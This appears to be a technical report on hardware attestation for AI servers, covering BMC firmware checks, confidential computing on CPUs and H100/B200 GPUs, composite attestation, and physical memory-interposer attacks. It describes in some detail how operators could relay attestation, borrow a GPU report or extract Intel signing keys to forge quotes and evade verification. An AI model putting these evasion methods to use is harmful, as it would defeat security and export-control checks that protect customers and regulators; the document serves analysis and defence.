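A measurement describes the firmware as it was when the root of trust measured it. If a verifier checks a BMC every Monday, an attacker could install malicious firmware on Tuesday and restore the approved version on Sunday. Both Monday reports would be accurate, but they would not reveal the change. NVIDIA's list of measurements labels some firmware hashes "cached" without stating when the root of trust computes them, which makes the timing harder to judge.

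Baker and colleagues consider this problem for AI chips in a working paper on how governments could verify each other's compliance with AI agreements. Their scheme requires certain firmware to be present at all times, and they list several ways to show that it is. These methods could also apply to a BMC, but they are untested outlines.

On devices that allow secure boot to be disabled, the simplest measure is a firmware update that removes that option. Baker and colleagues note that vendors have tried this and left exploitable flaws.

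A secure counter in the hardware would go up by one for every clock cycle in which the device ran without properly signed firmware, and nothing could reduce it. If the counter had the same value on both Mondays, no unsigned firmware ran during the week. But the counter depends on the signature check, and the altered Supermicro images passed the update check, so a counter that relied on the same faulty check would not have changed. The counter would also miss old firmware with a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the ratchet had ruled that version out.

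Randomly timed queries would make it risky to swap the firmware at all. Suppose the verifier sends an average of r queries per hour, at independent random times, and the attacker needs the malicious firmware in place for t hours. The chance that no query arrives during that time is

P = e^(−rt).

With one query an hour, an attacker who needs six hours has about a 0.25% chance of avoiding every query. With one query a day, the chance is about 78%.

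The calculation assumes that the attacker can't restore the approved firmware after a query arrives and still answer in time, which is why Baker and colleagues specify a low-latency response. NVIDIA's current interface for the BMC isn't designed for low-latency responses. The BMC starts a background task, and the verifier repeatedly checks whether it has finished, so a slow answer is normal. Baker and colleagues also warn that such queries may be incompatible with an air gap, which keeps a secure system disconnected from outside networks.

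Sensors outside the chip could provide evidence that doesn't depend on its firmware. For example, a power meter could show that a device had run continuously since the last check. If the device loads new firmware only when it starts up, continuous operation suggests that the firmware hasn't changed. In a related proposal, the verifier gives the device a password at start-up, and the device keeps it only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A device that can still return the password has probably stayed on. A power meter would probably be less useful for a BMC than for an AI chip, because a BMC uses little power and can restart while the rest of the server keeps running. Neither method detects code that an attacker injects into memory without a restart.

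Relaying weakens the random queries too. If T's BMC can forward each query to H and return the answer before the deadline, the answers prove only that some clean BMC was available each time. The verifier needs the record of tray keys here too.

### Forwarding without rewriting any firmware

The operator can avoid all of these checks by leaving the measured firmware unchanged, because requesting a signed report is a normal function of a BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes the process on BlueField cards, which uses Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. A client with a valid username and password chooses a nonce and sends it to the BMC, which returns measurements signed by the component the client selects. The BMC cannot check whether the client generated the nonce or received it from someone else.

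An operator with the passwords could put an ordinary computer at the address where the verifier expects a server and program it to forward each challenge to a genuine server elsewhere. The genuine server's BMC would respond as designed, with accurate measurements showing approved firmware, intact fuses and an unchanged counter. The forwarding computer would not appear in those measurements because it has no root of trust and nobody asked it for a report.

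The verifier could demand evidence from every device between itself and the chip, but it would have to rely on the operator for a complete list of those devices. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a cluster mixes compliant chips with malicious ones that don't follow the verification rules. They propose that compliant chips refuse to work with any chip that can't present a certificate signed by the verifier. This could keep an unapproved processor out of a computation, but it wouldn't expose the forwarding computer, which only carries messages, as a network switch does.

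An intruder can use part of the same shortcut, because borrowing an answer from a clean BMC requires only a valid login for that BMC, not control of its firmware. NVIDIA's researchers extracted the complete user database from the BMC they reviewed. BlueField's BMC records each request for measurements in its event log, so a cloud company might catch an intruder by searching those logs for requests it didn't make. An export-control official would have to get the logs from the operator.

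## Confidential computing on the CPU and GPU together

An operator can relay attestation without changing any measured firmware, so checking the controllers can't stop every relay. Confidential computing instead treats the whole host as hostile and tries to keep the customer's data secret by processing it only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). These are areas of hardware that the host's software can't read or change. An AI server needs one TEE in the CPU and another in the GPU, and the two have to exchange data over connections that the host controls.

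### A virtual machine that the host cannot read

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs inside the CPU's TEE. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate temporary key that the host never receives. The hypervisor still starts and stops the CVM and decides which devices it gets, but it can read the CVM's memory only in encrypted form.

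Devices can't read this memory either. To send data to a device, the CVM encrypts the data and copies it into a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory. That is enough for a disk or a network card, which can store or forward the data without decrypting it. A GPU has to decrypt the data to compute on it, so it needs a key shared with the CVM and protected memory of its own. NVIDIA introduced both with the H100. In confidential mode, the H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reading it.

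This arrangement should withstand an attacker who can do more than move GPUs between CVMs. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, describe a threat model in which the attacker may also control the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, alter traffic on the PCIe link, change the GPU's settings through the BMC, and overwrite the GPU's VBIOS. The model covers nearly everything an intruder can do except denial of service.

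Overwriting the VBIOS shouldn't help the attacker much, because the GPU runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature, and a verifier can use the attestation report to identify and reject an old version.

### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

Several processors inside the H100 share the security work. Gu and colleagues inferred their roles:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on the firmware that other processors will run.
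- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and negotiates keys with the driver.
- SEC2, another security processor, verifies and decrypts commands from the CVM. It also appears to produce the attestation report.
- The copy engines move data between protected and unprotected memory. They encrypt data on the way out and decrypt it on the way in.

The GPU driver runs inside the CVM, out of the host's reach. It sets up the connection as follows:

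1. The driver gives the GPU the first part of the GSP's firmware, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it.
2. The driver opens an SPDM session with the GSP, and the two agree on a master secret. The host carries these messages but can't work out the secret from them.
3. The driver and the GPU each derive the same set of working keys from the master secret.
4. A verifier in the CVM requests an attestation report, checks it, and allows the GPU to start work.
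5. From then on, the sender encrypts sensitive data before placing it in a staging buffer, and the receiver decrypts it in its own protected memory.

On the H100, the third step produces 44 keys. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which have separate keys for each direction and for user and system software. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, also found 44 keys in use. Each copy-engine channel keeps a counter that increases with every message, so a message fails the check if the host resends it.

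The scheme depends on the driver, which holds the session keys, but the GPU's report does not cover the driver. CENSUS warns that a compromised driver could tamper with the SPDM session and recommends checking the driver from the CPU's side, for example by validating the whole file system that contains it.

### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the CVM and the GPU. They assigned one H100 to a CVM on an AMD server, added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and examined the staging buffers from the host. They found six data paths, each with its own form of protection.

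| Data path | What it carries | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Tasks for the GPU and its replies | The host can read the headers but not the contents, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Reads and writes of GPU memory | The time taken may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of memory errors | The host can see when the GPU logs a new fault |
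| Unified memory | Operations on an address space that the CPU and GPU share | The host can alter some queue fields, but the GPU should reject commands without a valid signature |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory after use | The host can read the commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Model weights, user data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed-source |

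The weaknesses are mostly in the metadata. For example, the driver encrypts the contents of each command to the GSP but leaves the queue's headers and position markers in plain text. A compromised host can read these to see when the driver sends commands, and it might make the GPU skip or repeat a command by changing the markers.

None of these findings lets the host read a customer's prompts or model weights. The researchers inferred the possible manipulations from unprotected fields and did not demonstrate complete attacks. But CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, carries the most valuable data, and the researchers could examine it least. They saw the CUDA driver fetch the keys for encrypted transfers, which suggests it uses them, but they could not confirm that it protects everything it should. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

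### What a relay achieves against an encrypted session

Suppose a customer's CVM runs in machine F, which has no H100, and F's host redirects the CVM's GPU traffic to G, an H100 in machine M. The driver opens its SPDM session with G, so only the CVM and G have the keys. The hosts of both machines can delay or drop the encrypted messages, but they can't read the customer's data. The customer gets a genuine H100, though in a different machine from the one it expected.

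This relay would be much harder to build than one that forwards a single report. F's host would have to imitate an H100 on the PCIe link and copy the contents of the staging buffers across the network quickly enough for the driver to keep working. Gu and colleagues did not test this. An operator could more easily run the whole CVM in M and have F forward the customer's network connection.

The host can also assign the CVM a different GPU in the same server. This shouldn't expose anything that a previous customer left on that GPU. Gu and colleagues believe, based on NVIDIA's patents, that SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

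Confidential computing therefore protects a cloud customer's data but doesn't help an export-control official stop a smuggler from relaying an H100's attestation responses. The smuggler can relay the traffic without reading it, so encryption doesn't prevent this.

### The GPU report does not name the virtual machine

Even the cloud customer's question is harder to answer when the verifier is outside the CVM, because the GPU's report identifies neither the server nor the CVM that is using the GPU.

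Suppose a company offers a chatbot and promises to process prompts only on confidential GPUs. A user's verifier receives valid evidence from the company's CVM and a valid report from G, but these don't prove that the CVM is connected to G. The company could have obtained G's report from another server while its CVM sends the prompts to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, where the host can read them. TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server, exploited this lack of a verified connection between the CVM and the GPU.

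A customer who controls the software in the CVM is in a better position, because that software can request the GPU's report through the same driver that holds the session keys and refuse to send data if the check fails. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) relies on this property and argues that the SPDM session ties all later traffic to the GPU that passed attestation. An outside verifier needs evidence that the CVM performed this check.

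### Composite attestation

Composite attestation provides that evidence by including the GPU's report in the CVM's own attestation. The CPU's signed statement about a CVM, called a quote, contains measurements of the CVM's firmware and software. On Intel TDX, the quote also has a 64-byte field that software in the CVM can fill with any data. The host can't change this field without invalidating the signature.

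Let n be the verifier's nonce and pk a public key that the CVM has generated for the session. The CVM asks the GPU for a report on n and receives the evidence E, which consists of the report and its certificates. It then computes a hash of all three:

d = H(n ‖ pk ‖ E).

The symbol ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. A common hash function, SHA-512, produces exactly 64 bytes, so d fits in the field. The CPU's attestation key, sk_CPU, then signs d together with the CVM's measurements, m_CVM:

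Q = Sign(sk_CPU, (m_CVM, d)).

The CVM sends Q, E and pk to the verifier, which accepts them if four conditions hold:

- the signatures on Q and E are valid and lead to the CPU and GPU makers' root certificates;
- m_CVM is on the list of permitted measurements;
- E contains n, and the GPU's measurements match the reference values;
- the hash of n, pk and E equals d.

If the host swaps in a report from another GPU, E changes and the hash no longer matches. The hash also doesn't match if the host replaces pk with its own key. If the hash matches, the verifier can encrypt its secrets with pk, and only the CVM can decrypt them.

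The hash shows that software in the CVM had the GPU's evidence, but not where the software got it. A malicious program could download a report from another server and hash that instead. The condition on m_CVM is therefore essential. The verifier has to know that the approved software takes evidence only from the GPU it is using, and that the operator can't replace that software. The GPU signs nothing about the CVM, so the link between them depends entirely on the CPU side. Anyone who obtained sk_CPU could sign any values of m_CVM and d.

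The verifier must also trust the companies behind the quote. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's attestation key, so Intel could in principle re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

### How existing designs make the link

Intel offers composite attestation through its Trust Authority service. Software in the CVM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU separately and sends both to Intel, which verifies the CPU's quote and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel then returns one signed result that contains both verdicts. Intel recommends this over attesting the GPU alone, which it says is not a complete solution. But two passing verdicts don't necessarily show that the CPU and GPU are paired. Intel's description even allows for a GPU in a remote server, as long as the driver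 runs on that server too. A verifier that needs to confirm the pairing should therefore check that the CPU's quote covers the GPU's evidence.

When CENSUS tested Google Cloud in April 2025, Intel's composite method did not work there, so CENSUS linked the two attestations itself. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the CVM. The program creates a key pair and a TLS certificate, then requests a CPU quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate. After checking the quote, the client opens a TLS connection, confirms that the server presents the same certificate, and receives the GPU's attestation result over that connection. Because the CPU quote does not contain the GPU's evidence, the client relies on the attested CVM having sent it.

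In this design, the CVM generates the nonce for the GPU, so the client has to trust the program in the CVM to choose a new one each time. That trust is reasonable if the quote covers the program.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Manifold Labs service that rents out servers owned by anonymous, untrusted providers. About every 72 minutes, a validator sends each CVM a new nonce. The CVM obtains the GPUs' attestation report, combines it with details about the server, and embeds the result in the user-data field of its TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so the CVM presumably embeds a hash and sends the full evidence alongside the quote. A server that fails any check receives no more work.

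The service also records the IP address from which each CVM first attests and rejects later requests from any other address. Patidar and colleagues intend this to stop a provider from moving the CVM to another machine. It makes casual copying harder, but a provider could still forward traffic through the old address.

Chantasantitam and colleagues use composite attestation to prove what a machine did as well as what it is. Their prototype, on TDX and an H100, produces a quote for a particular job, such as fine-tuning a model. The quote covers the type of job, the verifier's challenge, and hashes of the inputs and outputs, and its measurements include the GPU's attestation. They checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and found that it met its security goals. Their model excludes an attacker who physically swaps GPUs or attaches a device to the memory connections, though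 an operator could do either.

These designs produce results in different formats, so a customer who uses several verification services has to interpret each service's results separately. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026), Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. The format includes an overall verdict, details for each component, and a temporary public key for delivering secrets to the CVM.

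It also has an optional entry, set to "true", "false" or "unknown", that records whether the verifier has proof that all the components are bound to one another. A company that wants to rule out a borrowed GPU report should require "true", because otherwise it could accept a result in which every component passed but the pairing was unknown.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of GPUs never changes after the CVM starts. If someone adds a GPU later, the old attestation result no longer describes the machine, so the platform has to block such changes. Manifold's repeated checks would limit how long a change could go unnoticed, but they would not prevent it.

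None of these designs prevents an operator from relaying the complete package. If F forwards the verifier's challenge to a CVM in M, that CVM can return a matching CPU quote and GPU report from M. The proposed format includes an identifier for the physical platform that contains the CPU. A verifier that recorded which GPUs appeared with which platform could detect when someone moved a GPU to another server, but it would still need separate proof of the server's location.

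### Several GPUs in one machine

Large models often need more memory than one GPU has, so the GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The first software for the H100's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM, so it didn't have to protect this traffic. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that lets a CVM use several GPUs. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but on the H100 it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve performance. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker who can intercept data on the NVLink connections or at the switches may be able to read or alter it.

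This is a particular concern for a service like Manifold's. Patidar and colleagues assume that the provider has full physical control of the server, but they run the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode. On an H100 server, a provider with the right equipment might be able to read data as it passes between GPUs. Attestation would not reveal this, because the GPUs would be genuine and configured as expected.

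Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, add encryption for NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used it on a server with eight B200 GPUs in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Kostal and colleagues still assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, so their proposed format does not yet cover a model split across several GPUs connected by NVLink.

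### Giving the GPU direct access to protected memory

Staging buffers slow transfers and require NVIDIA's programmers to decide which data to protect on each path. Gu and colleagues note that this increases the risk of leaving some data exposed. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would remove the need for staging buffers by admitting the GPU to the CVM's protected area.

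TDISP relies on a trusted security manager on the CPU's side and another inside the device. Admission works roughly as follows:

1. The host assigns a GPU to the CVM and starts an SPDM exchange between the two security managers.
2. The CPU's manager checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the CVM.
3. The CVM decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it does, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. A related standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link between them.

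The CPU hardware restricts each device to the memory of the CVM that accepted it. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

TDISP could also strengthen the link between the GPU and the CVM. With staging buffers, the driver is the only component on the CPU's side that takes part in the pairing. TDISP adds the CPU's security manager, so a future quote could in principle identify the GPU the CVM is using. An operator could still relay such a quote from another building.

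### What is available in late 2026

Composite attestation is available commercially. Intel's documentation from June 2026 lists support for the H100 and B200, on customers' own hardware and with some cloud providers. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in a typical AI server.

The service normally depends on NVIDIA's verifier being online. If NVIDIA responds slowly, the nonce may expire before attestation finishes, and if NVIDIA doesn't respond, Intel issues no result. Customers can use a local verifier instead, but it still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

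The common result format is at an earlier stage than Manifold's service, which is already in production, according to Patidar and colleagues. Kostal and colleagues published the current version of the format in May 2026 as an individual draft, which the IETF has not endorsed and which expires on 22 November.

TDISP is not yet ready for general use with NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supports only staging buffers on both H100-generation and Blackwell GPUs. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers plan to add more. Asad and Grunseid tested a newer NVIDIA driver in June 2026 and found that it still used staging buffers.

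### The performance cost on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential mode slows AI workloads. They ran each workload on the same B200 server with the protections on and off, keeping the disks and model files identical.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
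| Inference on four GPUs, with well-configured software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, with well-configured software | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with unmodified software | About 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU's calculations ran at almost full speed. Most of the cost came from communication, starting with the commands that the CPU sends to launch small programs on the GPU. Each launch took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12. One inference program made around 185 launches for each step of text generation, which added

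185 × 12 μs ≈ 2.2 ms

to a step that normally took 4.5 ms. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches and submitting it as one. In a synthetic test, recording the whole sequence reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The high losses with unmodified software had a related cause. The program normally copied each result back to the CPU while the GPU worked on the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A software patch restored the overlap and removed nearly all of the loss.

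Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10–18% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small messages. It slows training more than inference because GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data during training. Asad and Grunseid found that an operator could reduce the slowdown for inference by splitting a model across fewer GPUs.

These results come from a company with a commercial interest in confidential computing, although it says NVIDIA has reported similarly low overheads for inference. The company assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long it takes to attest or start a CVM. It tested only one server, so the figures don't show how much confidential mode would slow a training run across thousands of GPUs, where much of the traffic passes between servers.

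## Physical attacks that extract or borrow attestation evidence

Composite attestation depends on keeping the CPU's attestation key secret, because only the CPU's signature connects a virtual machine to its GPU. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open an Intel server can extract the secrets used to produce that signature with equipment costing less than $1,000. One group then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in another computer, while the workload ran unprotected.

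The three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all place an interposer between a memory module and its slot on the server board. An interposer is a device that sits between two components and observes or alters their signals.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A CPU keeps most of a virtual machine's data in separate memory modules, so the data travel over wires that an attacker with physical access can tap. The CPU encrypts the data before sending them. On current server CPUs, the ciphertext C depends on the encryption key K, the memory address a and the data P:

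C = E(K, a, P).

If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, it produces the same ciphertext both times. *TEE Anchor* identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can see when a value repeats. If the observer also knows which few values a program might have stored, the repeats can show which one it used. According to Intel, WireTap built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their contents. Software that signs data is a good target because it processes its private key in small pieces, and each piece determines which value the software reads from a short table. In TEE.fail, a single signature was enough to reveal the whole key.

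The connection between the CPU and GPU doesn't have this weakness. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each encrypted message uses a new 96-bit value, so two identical messages look different once encrypted. Memory encryption could also use a changing value, but the CPU would have to keep track of one for every block of memory.

Intel's older TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The PC version varied the encryption with every write, but it covered at most a few hundred megabytes of memory. When Intel brought SGX to servers, it switched to deterministic encryption, which could cover up to a terabyte.

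### The three attacks compared

Attacks on the memory connection are older than these three. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) inferred what a protected program was doing from the unencrypted addresses that the CPU sent to memory. They estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs argued that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory. In *TEE.fail*, a summary of their own attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that hobbyists could build the equipment for it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

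| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' institutions | Georgia Tech and Purdue | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Protections affected | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon CPUs | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
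| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access required | The server's memory slots | Brief access to the memory slots | The memory slots and control of the operating-system kernel |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic |
| Main result | Extracted a signing key and forged SGX quotes | Read and wrote SGX-protected memory; forged SEV-SNP reports | Extracted an Intel key and forged SGX and TDX quotes; extracted keys from software in an AMD virtual machine |

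*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack and reports that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The attacker can remove the equipment afterwards and keep using the stolen key.

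Battering RAM is cheaper because it doesn't need an instrument to record the traffic. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the CPU does not protect. Intel and AMD added a check for such duplicates after an earlier attack by the same team, but the check runs when the server starts. According to the team's Black Hat abstract, which cysecstream (2026) reposted, the new interposer evades the check by changing the addresses while the server is running.

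AMD's newest CPUs hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks software that looks for repeated ciphertexts. An interposer bypasses this protection by reading the wires directly. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. These keys belonged to the software in the virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system.

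### From one Intel key to any quote

On Intel servers, a small Intel-signed program holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel certifies the PCK, which certifies the attestation key that signs quotes. SGX and TDX both depend on this program.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then create their own attestation keys, certify them with the PCK and sign any quote they wanted. A computer without Intel's protection, or even without an Intel CPU, could present these quotes as evidence that it was running approved software inside TDX.

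The researchers tested the attack on isolated copies of deployed systems. One of these systems was BuilderNet, a group of servers that assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and use TDX to keep pending trades secret. A dishonest operator with a forged quote could join the group, obtain its configuration secrets and profit by trading ahead of other users.

### The borrowed GPU report

The researchers next attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX, including ones that use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. They targeted two such applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. A user of the chat interface would have believed a protected GPU was processing their prompts, but the operator could have read them.

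The researchers presented a valid report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer. They did not extract a key from the GPU or forge its report. Goodin quotes them explaining that they didn't need to own a GPU because the report was borrowed.

This is the relay attack, carried out against software that customers use. The attacker's server has no protected GPU and passes off a report from a genuine GPU in another machine as its own. The verifier didn't check whether the GPU that signed the report was the one doing the work. NVIDIA's report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so the verifier relied on the CPU's evidence to link the two, and the researchers could forge that evidence.

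### Whether composite attestation would have caught it

Composite attestation would detect a borrowed GPU report if the CPU's keys were still secret, because the borrowed report would not match the hash the CPU signs.

With an extracted PCK, the attacker can meet all four of the verifier's conditions:

- The signatures are valid. The attacker signs the quote Q with a key that leads to Intel's root certificate, and G signs the GPU evidence E.
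- The virtual machine's measurements, m_CVM, are on the permitted list because the attacker copies them from the list.
- E contains the verifier's nonce n, which the attacker forwards to G, and G runs approved firmware.
- The hash of n, pk and E equals d because the attacker computes d from those three values.

With a forged quote, the attacker also chooses the session key pair, so the verifier encrypts its secrets with a public key whose private key the attacker holds, and the customer's data go to the attacker. Relaying a complete, genuine package does less damage because the data still go to a protected virtual machine, though in the wrong place.

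TDISP might allow future quotes to name the GPU, but that would not fix this if the same PCK certified them, because the attacker could name any GPU. Customers could avoid relying on the CPU by encrypting data directly to a key that only the GPU holds. But in the current design, the GPU's encrypted session ends at the driver in the virtual machine, where software handles the data unencrypted.

### What the manufacturers replied

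Intel and AMD both replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore did not plan to assign WireTap and Battering RAM a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement on the later attack. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can make it harder to read memory from a machine that is off, but distinguished this from tapping memory while a virtual machine runs.

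NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, combined with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. Its published threat model is less clear than those of Intel and AMD. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but include basic ones, and they state the goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. For data in the virtual machine's memory, though, they rely on the CPU makers' encryption. NVIDIA therefore promised protection against a kind of attack that Intel and AMD explicitly exclude.

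Goodin found more than a dozen organisations that had given confusing, misleading or false assurances about the TEEs they use. Anthropic, for example, had written that a secure enclave for chat data would include protections against physical attacks. Meta told him that WhatsApp's system has extra measures to stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD hardware that system uses.

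### Whether the exclusion is reasonable

The manufacturers' position is defensible for a customer of a large cloud company. The main threat is an intruder who controls software, while these three attacks require someone to open a server, and large providers have guards, cameras and rules about who may handle equipment. A dishonest employee or a tampered delivery is still possible, and Goodin adds that a government might be able to order a provider to attack its own servers.

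The position is much less helpful to customers who rent from strangers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says a TEE is meant to separate who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If the protection fails whenever the person running the chip opens the server, the customer has to trust that person again. An anonymous provider in Manifold Labs' service is the kind of attacker that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

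Export-control officials have the same problem, since the suspected smuggler owns the servers. A stolen PCK could also defeat a check that would otherwise catch some smuggling. Suppose an inspector records that GPU G always appears with the CPU in F. If the smuggler moves only the GPU abroad, a composite quote from its new server should show a different CPU. But if the smuggler had extracted the PCK from F's CPU, they could keep signing quotes that pair F with G, wherever G went. The smuggler would still need a real GPU for every GPU identity they presented, because none of these attacks extracted NVIDIA's keys.

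Other physical attacks may become cheaper too. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted NVLink traffic between H100-generation GPUs. It adds that equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. That is an obstacle today, but people made a similar argument about memory, which Chuang and colleagues attacked using old, cheap instruments not designed for the task.

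### Why one extracted key affects every verifier

A verifier normally accepts a quote from any CPU with a valid certificate and up-to-date firmware. An attacker can therefore buy a server with the right CPU, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign quotes for a different machine, without opening the server the customer means to use. Parno assumed this kind of attacker in the cuckoo attack.

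This partly removes the distinction between an intruder and an operator, because an intruder who has diverted a customer's connection but can't enter the data centre could answer the customer's challenge with a key from their own server. The customer would accept the answer unless they also checked that the quote came from one of the provider's CPUs. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

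Attackers can also copy an extracted PCK and use it to certify quotes for any number of false machines, whereas a relay needs a genuine machine to answer every challenge. The certified quotes would all trace back to one CPU's certificate, so a verifier that kept records might detect the reuse.

Systems that share a secret among many machines are at greater risk, because a break-in at one exposes all of them. Secret Network, a blockchain that processes private data inside SGX, gave every validating server the same master key. WireTap used a forged quote to join the test network and obtain the secret seed that underlies the network's data protection. TEE.fail reached the master key without forging a quote, by extracting a private key directly from Secret Network's own protected program. Better protection for Intel's attestation keys alone would therefore not have stopped the second attack.

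### What revocation can repair

If a manufacturer learns that a CPU's key has leaked, it can revoke that CPU's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject the CPU's quotes. If a firmware flaw caused the leak, the manufacturer can also release a fix and have verifiers reject CPUs that still run the old version.

Neither revoking certificates nor replacing keys works well against an interposer. A forged quote looks like a genuine one, and the attacker has no reason to disclose the theft, so the manufacturer may never know which certificate to revoke. Replacing the key leaves the underlying weakness in place, so the attacker can repeat the attack on the new key. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a CPU after sale. Revoking every vulnerable CPU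 would disable attestation for nearly all of Intel's confidential-computing customers. Revocation also can't recover data that an attacker has already decrypted.

Manufacturers have been slow to withdraw trust from flawed hardware, even when they could fix the flaws. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in 2022.

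Software developers can make some data harder to recognise in encrypted memory. TEE.fail suggests storing a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, beside every 64 bits of sensitive data. The CPU encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, so each counter would share a block with the data, and the ciphertext would change whenever the counter did. This doubles the space the data occupy, and developers would have to do it everywhere a secret might appear.

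Another approach is to accept only CPUs from an approved list. Secret Network did this after WireTap and stopped admitting new servers. Intel likewise suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. An approved list would keep out a stranger's server, but a dishonest operator whose CPU is on the list could still extract that CPU's key.

### What changed in 2026

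Newer CPUs have not removed the weakness. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 offer an integrity mode that can detect some altered memory contents, and Intel says this adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode would not detect TEE.fail, because its interposer records traffic without altering it. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, partly because Intel had dropped the stronger PC version of SGX for performance reasons.

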